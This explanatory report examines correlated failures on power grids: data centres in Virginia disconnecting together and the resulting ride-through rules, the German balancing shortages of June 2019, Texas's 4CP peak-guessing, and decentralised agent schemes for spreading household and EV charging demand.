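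With less demand, the frequency rose from its American target of 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage also rose, because the lines were carrying less power, and peaked at 7 per cent above normal. Operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC considered neither rise dangerous but warned that a larger loss of demand could be, and that an uncontrolled return of so much demand could disturb the grid again.

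### Why nobody saw the total

The counting rule makes sense for the owner of one data centre. Three dips in a minute suggest that a nearby line is failing, and the site relies on its batteries during every dip. Starting the generators early uses some diesel but protects the computers. If the effect on frequency is proportional to size, a single 50 MW site raises the frequency by less than 0.002 Hz when it disconnects. Even the large loss would have looked like a success to the operator of each site. According to an article in POWER Magazine, a data centre's own event log doesn't show the trouble on the grid as a problem.

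In Virginia, the system operator had no way to add up these separate decisions. Equipment suppliers and data-centre owners chose the settings, and NERC's standards did not apply to them. Similar settings had spread through common engineering practice, though no rule required them. Grid planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of large amounts of demand. In Germany, by contrast, the shared setting came from a published rule, so anyone with figures for solar capacity could work out how much would disconnect.

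The counters and the reclosing breakers caused the loss together, though each system was sensible and worked as designed. A list of the counter settings alone would therefore not have been enough to predict it. If each pair of dips had come more than a minute after the previous pair, no counter would have reached three. Counters set at five would not have reached their limit even in the actual sequence, because no minute of it contained more than four dips.

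### A larger loss in July 2026

Data centres in the same part of Virginia dropped about another 1,500 MW of load on 17 February 2025, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published by PJM Inside Lines. PJM is the system operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. The largest loss of load yet came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor worked loose on another 230-kilovolt line.

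PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW in just over a minute, and the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Wharton (2026) presented these figures in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, with preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. Dominion's area lost about 22 per cent of its demand. PJM brought supply and demand back within the permitted range in nine minutes (the standards allow 30), and the customers returned within half an hour.

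PJM and Dominion describe two waves of data centres disconnecting, but the order of events isn't settled. Dominion logged a first loss of 2,970 MW, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage then made data centres drawing another 1,099 MW disconnect. If this account is right, the first group's response triggered the second's, and a similar event on a grid with more data centres could spread further. However, Dominion timed the second loss at 7:57:40, ten seconds after the breakers last closed onto the fault, so another voltage dip could also have caused it. PJM's readings show nearly the whole drop in load by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave.

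The breakers followed nearly the same timing as in 2024, trying again to reclose about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault. Dominion logged the first large loss of load eight seconds after the third dip, which would fit counters set to disconnect sites after three dips, but the companies have not identified the settings responsible. In January 2025 NERC had advised grid companies to consider sensitive loads when configuring automatic reclosing. Eighteen months later, the same reclosing sequence could still affect sites that were prone to disconnecting.

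PJM had also seen the problem before on the supply side. Wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set the electronics, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

### Alerts and rules for large loads

Such losses have also happened in Texas. The state's system operator, ERCOT, told a NERC (2026) technical conference about a series of them since 2023, most involving only cryptocurrency mines. NERC also published an incident review of crypto-mining sites in January 2026.

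NERC began with advice. It sent grid companies an alert about large loads in 2025 and learned from the replies that they generally lacked adequate procedures for computing sites. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". They include the following:

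- Planners should collect the settings of each site's protection and uninterruptible power supplies, including the voltage and timing at which it would reconnect.
- They should use these data to simulate how much demand a fault could remove, and tell the system operator the result.
- Network owners should install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance.

Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but the alert did not oblige them to carry out the actions.

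The federal regulator, FERC, wanted more certainty than voluntary deadlines could offer. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, it ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year (FERC, 2026, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*). The first standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

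This first phase deals mainly with connection procedures and data. Wharton expected NERC to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027, covering how sites stay connected while voltage or frequency is abnormal. PJM filed its own ride-through rules with FERC on 16 November 2026 without waiting for NERC. They would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). PJM already serves about 10 GW of such sites and forecasts additions of up to 30 GW by 2030.

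Texas is slightly ahead. The first sites built to its new ride-through standard were about to open in November 2026, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper runs ON.energy, a vendor in this field, and argues that the standard has not slowed development.

### What a ride-through rule requires

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, sets a minimum time for which a site must stay connected at each voltage:

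| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110% and up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The longest dip of July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so the sites would have had to ride through every dip. Their batteries could still have taken over. Under the draft, a site may reduce its demand as far as necessary when the voltage is below 50 per cent of normal, provided that it restores at least 90 per cent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The peak voltage that evening, 7 per cent above normal, would not have justified disconnecting either.

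The draft also bans disconnection based only on the number of dips, unless a site's equipment needs such a limit. In that case, the site must be able to withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. The July 2024 sequence of six dips in 82 seconds just fits within this allowance.

Sites must stay connected indefinitely while the grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. This range allows a deviation of 1.2 Hz in either direction, six times the deviation at which German solar panels used to switch off.

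### Choosing between the remedies

Staggered limits suit the German panels because the grid needs some of them to switch off when supply exceeds demand, but it is difficult to get the right number to do so. Ideally, no data centres would disconnect during a fault in Virginia, because the breakers deal with the fault and each disconnection adds to the imbalance.

Staggering the limits would still have made the loss smaller. If the counters that disconnected the 1,260 MW had been divided equally among limits of three, four, five, six and seven dips in a minute, about 250 MW would have disconnected at the third dip and another 250 MW at the fourth, while the rest would have stayed connected. Ride-through could have avoided even this loss of about 500 MW.

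A gradual response has much the same effect on the grid as staggered limits. If each panel reduces its output a little as the frequency rises, total output falls smoothly and all the owners share the reduction. With staggered limits, the owners whose panels have the lowest limits always lose output first, but the method also works for old devices that can only be on or off. Britain's random delay for car chargers spreads the switching over time. For panels set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, a random delay would help only if the disconnections were far enough apart for the frequency to respond, and if each panel checked the frequency again before disconnecting.

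If every owner meets only the minimum ride-through requirement in PJM's draft, all the sites may still disconnect together once a deep voltage dip has lasted 0.25 seconds. Ordinary faults clear much faster, but a stuck breaker could prolong one. The rule therefore makes a mass disconnection much rarer but keeps the shared threshold. Requiring sites to exceed the minimum by different amounts would make the loss of load more gradual. The draft lets network owners set stricter requirements but does not call for them to vary the limits between sites.

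Reporting the settings lets the operator calculate the loss in advance and hold suitable reserves, change the reclosing times or ask particular sites to adjust, though it doesn't reduce the loss by itself. Owners can still choose how to protect their computers. The information has to stay current, because a software update can change how a site responds without any visible change to the building. In its alert, NERC therefore asks planners to treat changed settings as a reason for a new study.

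Both countries also had to decide which devices were too small to regulate. In May 2026 NERC was considering a threshold of 20 MW for sites connected at 60 kilovolts or more, but it later settled on 50 MW at 100 kilovolts. The new standards let smaller sites keep their counters. Fifty 30 MW sites whose counters have the same limit would add up to 1,500 MW, as much load as disconnected in Virginia in July 2024.

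## Forecasts that fail together in Germany and Texas

A company that buys the wrong amount of electricity rarely unbalances the grid on its own, because others err in the opposite direction. In June 2019, however, the shortfalls of many German companies added up, and on the 12th the country was about 10 GW short of power. Forecasters had misjudged the weather, but the system operators put more of the blame on traders who profited from being short. In Texas, a different problem arises even when forecasts are good. Large users predict when demand will peak in each summer month and switch off then, which can move the peak to an hour when they are running again.

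### How errors cancel or add up

Some of a company's forecast error is specific to that company, for example when a factory it supplies closes early, but some is shared with its competitors. If a weather model predicts clouds two hours too late, every company using it will expect too much solar power. A faulty data feed can have the same effect.

Suppose that n companies each have an error with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Then:

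variance of the total error = n × σ² + n × (n − 1) × ρ × σ²

With independent errors, only the first term remains. The second grows roughly with the square of the number of companies, so even a weak correlation soon dominates, as it did with the 100,000 home chargers. The table shows the result for 100 companies with a standard deviation of 50 MW each, if the total error follows a bell curve:

| Correlation between two companies | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of a shortage above 2,000 MW |
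|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 MW | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,651 MW | 11% |
| 0.3 | 2,770 MW | 24% |
| 1 | 5,000 MW | 34% |

A correlation of 0.3 arises if each company's error combines a shared part of about 27 MW and a separate part of about 42 MW. Across all 100 companies, the shared parts add up to 2,739 MW, while the separate parts mostly cancel and leave 418 MW.

This gives companies a poor guide to which errors to work on. If every company halved the separate part of its error, each company's error would fall from 50 to 34 MW, which would greatly improve its accounts, but the national error would fall by less than 1 per cent. Halving the shared part would reduce each company's error only to 44 MW but would nearly halve the national error, to 1,432 MW.

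### Three days in June 2019

Germany ran severely short of power on the morning of 6 June, for several hours around midday and in the afternoon of 12 June, and on the night of 25 June. The 12 June figure of about 10 GW comes from *Aktuelle Entwicklungen in der Regelleistung* (2020), a presentation by the country's four system operators.

On each of the three days, the operators needed more reserves than they had contracted, as the German government told parliament in *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019). The operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), lists the other means they could draw on, including extra power plants, industrial customers that had agreed to be switched off, purchases on the power exchange and emergency supplies from abroad.

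The companies responsible for keeping their portfolios balanced had not arranged enough power, although Germany had enough power stations. On 25 June, according to the government, 7 GW of generating capacity and flexible demand was still available on the market, and prices the day before had been moderate.

### What the weather explains

On 6 and 12 June, a fast-moving area of low pressure with a line of thunderstorms made wind and solar output hard to predict. Most of the forecast error was in wind, with a smaller part in solar. The same weather system affected many companies' plants, so this is the kind of error that does not cancel out.

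On 12 June, maintenance at the power exchange EPEX, a trading platform that traders shared, made the problem worse. It lasted from 9 to 10 a.m., while solar output was rising, so traders could hardly use the exchange to correct for errors in their forecasts. They could still trade directly with one another, but they had to find a partner first.

The weather can't explain the large shortage on 25 June, because the operators found no comparable forecast error that day. In their 2020 presentation, they also concluded that the wind errors on the other two days were too small to explain the size of the imbalances. The government had gone further in August 2019, saying that forecast errors by renewable plant operators could not explain the imbalances. The operators' account fits the evidence better because it allows that the weather contributed on the two stormy days.

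### Why companies gained by staying short

A company that is short can buy the missing power on the intraday market, where trading continues until shortly before delivery, or it can stay short and pay the imbalance price. On the three days, intraday prices for single quarter-hours rose as high as €1,300 per MWh while hourly prices stayed moderate. The rules tied the imbalance price only to the hourly prices, so traders could expect to pay much less by staying short than by buying power for the quarter-hour.

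Suppose that power for one quarter-hour costs €800 per MWh on the exchange, and traders expect an imbalance price of at most €300 per MWh. A company that is 100 MW short needs 25 MWh. Buying that amount would cost €20,000, while staying short should cost at most €7,500. A company that is not short could make a short sale. It would sell 25 MWh that it doesn't have for €20,000, expect to pay at most €7,500 for the gap, and keep at least €12,500. Every trader saw much the same prices, so many could make the same choice without communicating.

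To distinguish short sales from forecast errors, the operators compared the companies' output forecasts, trading schedules and actual imbalances. A forecast error is a difference between expected and actual output. In a short sale, a company sells more than it expects its plants to produce, so it can fall short even when its forecast is correct.

On all three days, large gaps opened in some portfolios only during intraday trading, at the same times as the national shortage. Some companies changed their schedules just as the intraday price rose above the highest imbalance price traders could expect. On 12 June, ten portfolios accounted for 3,000 MW of the shortage. One portfolio had a large gap even though its output closely matched what had been expected the day before.

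The operators bought electricity on the exchange to support the grid, but they may have bought power that did not exist. In their first analysis, they asked for an investigation into whether the sellers had delivered it. If a seller goes short to supply the operator, the purchase moves the shortage from one account to another and adds no power.

The regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, described the imbalances as too severe to result from power plant failures or fluctuations in renewable output in *New regulation for the calculation of the electricity imbalance price* (2020). By May 2020 it had found six companies in breach of their duty to balance their portfolios.

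Some breaches came from poor monitoring rather than clever trading. In announcing an earlier set of findings, Bundesnetzagentur (2020) criticised the practice of managing a portfolio by the published balance of the whole German system without checking the output of the portfolio's own plants. Companies that use this balance are relying on the same data feed, so they may all adjust in the same direction.

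In a separate inquiry into market manipulation, the regulator examined more than 100 million pieces of trading and portfolio data and found signs of false or misleading offers in 21 trading situations, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Grid agency initiates fine proceedings after 2019 power grid strains* (2020). The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explained in *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020) that the fine proceedings concerned whether traders had exploited the situation, while the earlier cases concerned the duty to balance. A company could therefore fail in that duty without manipulating the market.

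### The new German rules

The imbalance price had been low partly because the operators had changed how they chose their reserves. From October 2018 they gave more weight to the price a reserve owner asked for energy, in addition to the price for being available. Owners responded with low energy prices, which were used to calculate the imbalance price. The virtual power plant operator Next Kraftwerke argued that relying on the reserves could then be more profitable than buying power or improving forecasts.

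The main changes after June 2019 were:

| Date | Change | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2019 | The operators doubled the manual reserve from 1 to 2 GW | Large shortages from any cause |
| 31 July 2019 | They returned to choosing reserves by availability price alone | Cheap imbalances |
| December 2019 | The regulator adopted three provisions on careful balancing and faster investigation | Careless or deliberate shortages |
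| 1 July 2020 | The imbalance price began to follow late quarter-hour trades, with a margin | The gain from staying short |
| 2021 (planned) | A surcharge would rise with the imbalance, without an upper limit | The gain from staying short |

The margin introduced in July 2020 is 25 per cent of the exchange price, with a minimum of €10 per MWh. In the example above, an exchange price of €800 now leads to an imbalance price of at least €1,000 when the country is short. The short seller receives €20,000 for the 25 MWh and pays at least €25,000 for the imbalance.

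Germany already had a surcharge for severe shortages, but it applied in a single step, once the operators had activated 80 per cent of their reserves. It also ignored help from other sources, such as neighbouring countries, so it might not apply even when Germany needed more power than its own reserves could provide. The operators wanted to base the surcharge on the whole need and have it rise smoothly.

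The regulator had proposed a stricter rule that would make companies submit balanced schedules 15 minutes before delivery. The energy association bne (2019) objected that a balanced schedule can't prevent a forecast error that nobody has noticed. Statkraft (2019), which sells large amounts of renewable power, warned that companies could no longer trade on late forecast updates, so the operators would need more reserves. Both objections are sound for weather errors, but the rule makes more sense against a company that knows it is short of power.

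There is good evidence that imbalance prices affect how companies behave. The government reported that these prices rose noticeably after the July 2019 change and that companies became more disciplined. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026) cites a German study by Eicke and colleagues in which companies used less imbalance energy when its price was higher, even though the rules forbid deliberate imbalances at any price.

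The same responsiveness had helped Germany for years. In *Short-term electricity trading for system balancing*, Koch and Hirth (2019) calculated that the move from hourly to quarter-hourly trading alone reduced the use of balancing energy by 17 per cent. They also found strong evidence that companies respond efficiently to imbalance charges. The events of June 2019 are consistent with that finding, because companies followed the price when it gave them the wrong incentive.

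A higher imbalance price gives each company a reason to improve its forecasts, but it doesn't make the companies use different forecasts from one another. The larger reserve is the only change in the table that directly protects the grid when everyone misjudges the same storm.

### The Texan charge for transmission

Texas divides the cost of its transmission lines among large users by a method called four coincident peak, or 4CP. The method uses the 15-minute interval with the highest demand on the whole grid in each month from June to September. A large user's demand in just those four intervals, out of about 35,000 in a year, determines its transmission charge for the following year, according to Hashrate Index's *An AI GPU Just Responded to an ERCOT 4CP Signal* (2026).

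Suppose the charge is $60,000 a year per megawatt and a bitcoin mine normally draws 100 MW. If the mine switches off in one of the four intervals, its average across the four falls by 25 MW and it saves $1.5 million. If it loses $40 of profit for every megawatt-hour it doesn't use, a three-hour shutdown costs $12,000. Shutting down therefore pays on any afternoon with more than a 0.8 per cent chance of containing the month's peak. A mine that follows this reasoning will switch off on many afternoons that turn out not to contain the peak.

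Nobody knows the peak interval until the month is over, so users and their advisers forecast it. But the more users act on a forecast, the less likely it is to come true. Suppose that demand will reach 80 GW at 17:00 and 78.5 GW at 18:00 if nobody reacts, and that large users can cut 3 GW:

| What the users do | Demand at 17:00 | Demand at 18:00 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 GW | 78.5 GW | 17:00 |
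| All cut at 17:00 | 77 GW | 78.5 GW | 18:00 |
| All cut at 18:00 | 80 GW | 75.5 GW | 17:00 |
| 2.25 GW cut at 17:00 and 0.75 GW at 18:00 | 77.75 GW | 77.75 GW | Both |
| All cut in both hours | 77 GW | 75.5 GW | 17:00 |

If all the users cut at 17:00 and return an hour later, they still pay the full charge, and the peak falls by only 1.5 GW, half of what they cut. A forecast of 18:00 would also fail, because the peak would then stay at 17:00, so no forecast of a single hour can be correct if everyone cuts only in that hour.

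Splitting the users between the two hours lowers the peak further without losing more production. But each user would rather cut in both hours, because the second hour costs little compared with the charge it might avoid. If everyone does this and demand at 16:00 was going to be 78 GW, the peak moves to 16:00, and users have to start cutting even earlier.

Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* describes the same loop in practice, in which large users try to predict the peaks, and their cuts in demand then prevent them.

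### Miners, data centres and the operator's forecast

The hypothetical 3 GW cut is about the right order of magnitude for Texas. The state's system operator, ERCOT, had approved large users whose combined demand peaked at 3,352 MW, according to *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025). That is about 4 per cent of the state's record demand of 85,508 MW. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines accounted for more than 90 per cent of the large users' load.

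The figure is the most those users could have cut at that time, rather than a measured reduction. Other customers, such as factories, can also respond to the charge. The response is hard to measure because ERCOT can record only actual demand and has to estimate what demand would have been if customers had not responded.

Bitcoin mines are well suited to this because a mine that stops loses revenue but leaves no customer waiting. TheEnergyMag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) calls miners the most natural operators of flexible load and notes that low mining revenue has made every part of the power bill, including transmission, matter more.

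Computers that run AI may join them. In August 2026, after a signal predicted a peak, software cut the power of one AI chip to about a quarter of its normal level in less than half a second. Hashrate Index reports that no person intervened and that the chip's jobs continued. One chip makes no difference to the grid, but a few large data centres following the same company's signal could cut their demand by hundreds of megawatts at once, almost as suddenly as the sites in Virginia did.

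This makes demand harder for ERCOT to forecast, because it has to predict what users will do while they are acting on predictions of total demand. In *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, an ERCOT presentation, Butler describes how the response changes with the season. From June to September, the charge can cause dramatic cuts to start earlier in the afternoon. In other months, daytime demand usually varies little, but users may cut sharply as solar output fades and prices rise.

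ERCOT therefore combines several machine-learning models, and it found that accurate price forecasts improve its predictions of large users' demand. It also adjusts for growth in the number of mines. More mines behaving the same way produce larger cuts, so a model trained on last summer's cuts in megawatts would underestimate this summer's.

The cuts also come at the wrong time. ERCOT concluded in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) that the charge produces large reductions at the summer peaks but not when the system is under most stress. Stress is greatest when demand minus wind and solar output is highest, often in the evening or outside summer. On a sunny July afternoon, total demand may set a record while solar panels still supply much of it.

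### Texas reviews the charge

Texas Senate Bill 6 requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to review how the state shares transmission costs and to amend its rules by 31 December 2026, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. The commission set out its plan in July in *Proposal for Publication* (2026) and took comments until 11 August.

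The proposal would replace the four summer peaks with the peaks of all 12 months and measure each over 30 minutes. Under the earlier assumptions, correctly guessing one peak would then save the 100 MW mine about $500,000 instead of $1.5 million. The rate per megawatt would probably rise somewhat, because the average of the 12 monthly peaks is lower than the average of the four summer peaks.

This change alone would not stop users from guessing when peaks will occur. A three-hour shutdown would still cost the mine $12,000, so shutting down would save money on average whenever the chance of a peak exceeded 2.4 per cent. TheEnergyMag points out that users would have less at stake each month but would have to watch for peaks all year.

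A minimum charge, also in the proposal, could have a greater effect. Large users would pay for a minimum level of demand, however little they used at the peak. The commission proposed to fix this minimum for 20 years and asked whether to base it on something lower than a user's contracted peak or its own highest demand. If the minimum equalled the full contracted amount, cutting demand at the peak would save nothing on the transmission bill.

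That would make demand easier to forecast and stop large users from shifting costs to everyone else, but it would also remove a reason for them to cut their use when demand really is too high. In the two-hour example, the peak would rise from 78.5 GW back to 80 GW. Setting the minimum at part of the contracted demand would keep some of the incentive and some of the guessing.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

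A forecaster who knows how people will respond can include the response in the forecast. Suppose that a grid will be 300 MW short if nobody reacts, and that batteries always supply half of the shortage the operator announces. If it announces 300 MW, they supply 150 MW and the forecast is wrong by half. If it announces 200 MW, they supply 100 MW, and the shortage is indeed 200 MW. In general:

correct announcement = shortage without a response ÷ (1 + share of the announced shortage that batteries supply)

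The forecaster has to know that share. If the fleet has grown and now supplies 80 per cent of the announced shortage, announcing 200 MW brings 160 MW of battery power and leaves a shortage of only 140 MW. The formula also works only if the response is gradual. In the Texan example all the users switch at once, so no single announced hour is correct.

Elia has this problem with its provisional balancing price. Pavirani, Van Gompel and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, developed a way to choose the published price with the reaction in mind. It works in three steps:

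1. A group of neural networks forecasts the system imbalance for each of the next 15 minutes.
2. A set of virtual batteries, each controlled by a program that has learned to trade by trial and error, responds to possible published prices.
3. A search method best known from programs that play chess and Go tries out sequences of announcements and looks for those closest to the price that would result at the end of the quarter-hour.

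In simulations with Belgian data from 2023, the method made the published prices up to 20.4 per cent more accurate than Elia's current method does when the imbalance and the batteries' behaviour were known exactly. The improvement was at most 12.8 per cent when the imbalance was forecast and the batteries' response was uncertain. Much of the benefit therefore remains under realistic errors, at least when the batteries reacting to the prices resemble those in the model.

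Real companies might not resemble them for long. If the published price became more reliable, companies would probably trust it more and react more strongly, and the operator would have to update the model of their behaviour. Testing the method with companies that adapt to it would be sensible.

### Varied models, ranges and shared plans

Using different weather models could reduce shared errors. If the 100 companies in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.3, split equally among four forecast providers whose errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total error falls from 2,770 to 1,432 MW. Halving the shared error would have the same effect.

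But forecast providers often use the same satellite images and weather stations. If the correlation between the four providers' errors is 0.8, the total falls only to about 2,560 MW. A company also has little reason to choose a slightly worse forecast for the sake of variety, even if the grid would benefit. An operator could pay for an independent forecast and compare it with the sum of the companies' schedules, which would help reveal a shared mistake while there was still time to act.

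Publishing a forecast as a range instead of a single number helps if someone can act on it. Two days may have the same wind forecast but very different uncertainty, because one has steady weather and the other has a front passing through. An operator that knows this can buy extra reserves only for days like the second, rather than holding them all year.

Giving Texan users a range of likely peak hours would probably lead them to cut their consumption for longer. If a forecast gives 17:00 a 60 per cent chance of being the peak and 18:00 a 40 per cent chance, the bitcoin mine has good reason to shut down in both hours. The size of the charge affects its behaviour more than the quality of the forecast does.

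Sharing plans could help grid operators in both Germany and Texas. In 2019 the German operators could not add up each company's position across their four zones, because the standard contracts did not let them exchange the data. They asked for permission to exchange it and for daily readings from large customers' meters. The regulator proposed sending them these readings every working day, as the municipal utilities' association VKU (2019) noted in its reply. Such readings help identify a company that was short the day before, but they arrive too late to prevent that day's shortage.

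The Texas proposal would similarly give ERCOT access to billing-quality meter data for each large user. Advance notice would improve the forecast more. If users told ERCOT at noon that they would cut 3 GW at 17:00, ERCOT would expect the peak at 18:00. But if ERCOT then published that forecast, the users might change their plans, and the guessing would start again unless their notices were binding.

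Basing the charge on more hours reduces the reward for guessing correctly. If the charge depended on a user's average demand at 17:00 and 18:00, a user that cut at 17:00 would get half the maximum saving whichever hour had the peak, so it would gain nothing from knowing what the others planned. Texas could also choose the hours with the highest demand after subtracting wind and solar output, so that the cuts came when the grid needed them. Users would then have to forecast the weather as well as each other's actions, and an error in a shared weather forecast could lead them all to cut at the wrong time.

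## Simulated homes whose agents learn to spread their demand

Large users in Texas try to outguess one another, and simulated home batteries with identical controllers all charge at once. In simulation, agents can avoid both problems without a central controller. Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues simulated British homes with such agents in *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2011). Peak household demand fell by up to 17 per cent when the agents changed their plans a little at a time, but demand became more uneven than at the start when they all re-planned every day.

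Other researchers have had good results with cars that negotiate their charging times and with agents that learn by trial and error. In all these schemes the agents make their own decisions, but a well-designed price, shared training or slow adaptation makes them take account of one another, so they coordinate globally without anyone giving orders.

### Why careful planning creates a new peak

All the homes in the British simulation have a washing machine and a dryer, and 7 per cent also have electric heating. An agent schedules the machines to minimise the electricity bill plus a penalty for inconvenience, which grows with every half-hour that a machine runs earlier or later than the owner wanted. Such movable loads make up about 20 per cent of household electricity use.

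Ramchurn and colleagues first tested 500 homes under three tariffs. With a fixed price, demand was high in the morning and evening, when people were at home. A cheap off-peak rate and a price that changed every half-hour with the cost of generation both created new peaks at other times of day. Like the home batteries, the agents did not account for the effect of their combined demand on the price.

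A central computer could account for that effect by scheduling all the homes together. The researchers' computer could do this for at most 75 homes, so they estimated the best possible result for 5,000 homes from the trend in smaller groups.

### Changing plans slowly

In the decentralised scheme, each agent predicts the next day's prices from a weighted average of past ones. It then moves each machine only part of the way towards the best time:

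new delay = old delay + β × (best delay − old delay)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. If the best delay is four hours and β is 0.1, a machine that now starts without delay will start with a delay of 24 minutes tomorrow and about 46 minutes the day after. For heating, the agent makes a completely new plan with probability α on any given day.

A small invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that every home runs one machine in either of two hours, and that 60 per cent start out in the earlier one. An agent that re-plans picks the hour that was less busy the day before. The percentage of homes in the earlier hour then changes as follows:

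| Day | All homes re-plan daily | 20% re-plan daily | 5% re-plan daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 48 | 57 |
| 3 | 100 | 58 | 54 |
| 4 | 0 | 47 | 51 |
| 5 | 100 | 57 | 49 |
| 6 | 0 | 46 | 51 |

If every agent re-plans, the whole load jumps back and forth. If only 5 per cent do, the price can reflect each small move before the next group decides, and the load settles close to an even split. If 20 per cent do, the load approaches an even split sooner but keeps swinging by about 6 percentage points either way.

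The full simulation behaved much the same way. Ramchurn and colleagues measured how even demand was by the load factor, average demand divided by peak demand. It started at 0.6, and the best possible value was about 0.76. With α at 0.05, the load factor approached that value over several weeks. Higher values of α raised it faster at first but left demand less even, and when every agent re-planned daily, the load factor averaged only 0.55.

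The 17 per cent reduction would take roughly 2.5 GW off a British household peak of about 15 GW. Carbon emissions fell by up to 6 per cent, because the most polluting power stations ran less. When the researchers raised the share of homes with electric heating from 7 to 25 per cent, household demand rose by up to 31 per cent, but the scheme then cut the peak by 22 per cent.

It is less clear how much the agents cut bills. Homes with agents saved more than homes without them, whatever share of the population had agents, so the researchers expect everyone to adopt them eventually. But the scale on their graph of savings is labelled in per cent and ends at 0.09. If the label is right, the savings are less than a tenth of 1 per cent, and few owners would bother to adopt an agent. If the numbers are actually fractions, the savings could be several per cent.

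These results assume an average winter weekday, generation costs that rise steadily with demand, and no limits on how much power local wires can carry. The carbon figure is also based on the British power stations of the time. On a grid with a lot of solar power, level demand is no longer the cheapest and cleanest pattern, and agents would have to shift demand to sunny hours as well as avoid all using power at once.

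### Cars that negotiate before they charge

The British agents need days to find a good pattern, because each learns only from prices that have already occurred. Cars can do it in one evening if they exchange plans before they charge. Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, in *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, set out the following procedure:

1. The utility sends every car a forecast of the night's other demand and an estimate of the fleet's charging.
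2. Each car works out the cheapest plan for itself at the prices this implies and sends it to the utility.
3. The utility adds up the plans and broadcasts the new total.
4. The cars and the utility repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans stop changing. Later that night, each car follows its final plan.

With nothing more than this, the plans may swing back and forth from round to round, like the prices in the two-line model of home batteries. Ma and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the cost that each car minimises:

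cost of a plan = cost of the electricity + δ × (difference from the fleet's average plan)²

The penalty is for differing from the other cars, not for changing one's own plan. Its effect is easiest to see with identical cars that can charge in only two hours. Let z be the share of charging that the fleet put in the first hour in the last round, and x the share that one car will choose now. Suppose that the first hour costs 20 × (z − 0.5) cents more than the second. Applying the penalty once, to the difference between the two shares, the part of the car's cost that depends on x is

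20 × (z − 0.5) × x + δ × (x − z)²

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the cheapest choice:

x = z − (10 ÷ δ) × (z − 0.5)

Since all the cars make the same choice, x becomes the fleet's share for the next round, and

distance from an even split next = (1 − 10 ÷ δ) × distance now

The plans converge if δ is above 5. If δ is 20, the distance from an even split halves in each round, and the share in the first hour goes from 70 per cent to 60, 55 and 52.5. If δ is 4, the share goes from 70 per cent to 20 and then 95, after which the whole fleet jumps back and forth between the two hours. The two-line model has the same kind of condition, but here a designer can choose δ to meet it.

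Once the plans of identical cars have converged, each matches the average, so the penalty is zero and doesn't distort the result. Ma and colleagues proved that the plans of a very large fleet converge to a single Nash equilibrium, in which no car can lower its cost by changing only its own plan. The proof requires δ to lie in a range that depends on how steeply the price rises with demand. This condition may be hard to satisfy when the grid is close to capacity.

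In their simulation, about 30 per cent of the vehicles in the American Midwest were electric. Identical cars settled on charging schedules within a few rounds and exactly filled the night-time dip in demand. With a much smaller penalty, they never settled. When the cars needed different amounts of energy (10, 15 or 20 kWh), the penalty no longer fell to zero, and the result was close to the cheapest possible but did not reach it. Total demand was still level from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.

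The procedure needs a two-way link. For a 12-hour night with hourly plans and five rounds, each car sends 60 numbers. All the cars calculate at the same time, so their calculations take no longer in a larger fleet. The utility can't order a car to charge or stop, but it learns when each one plans to charge. The utility also has to forecast the rest of the demand correctly, because the cars don't renegotiate during the night.

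The utility can also do the slowing down itself. *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (2014) considers a case where the penalty is almost zero and repeating the exchange of plans makes the fleet's plans cycle. If each new broadcast is instead an average that includes earlier rounds, the plans settle and fill the night-time dip in demand. The utility can then adjust the slowing in one place rather than in every car.

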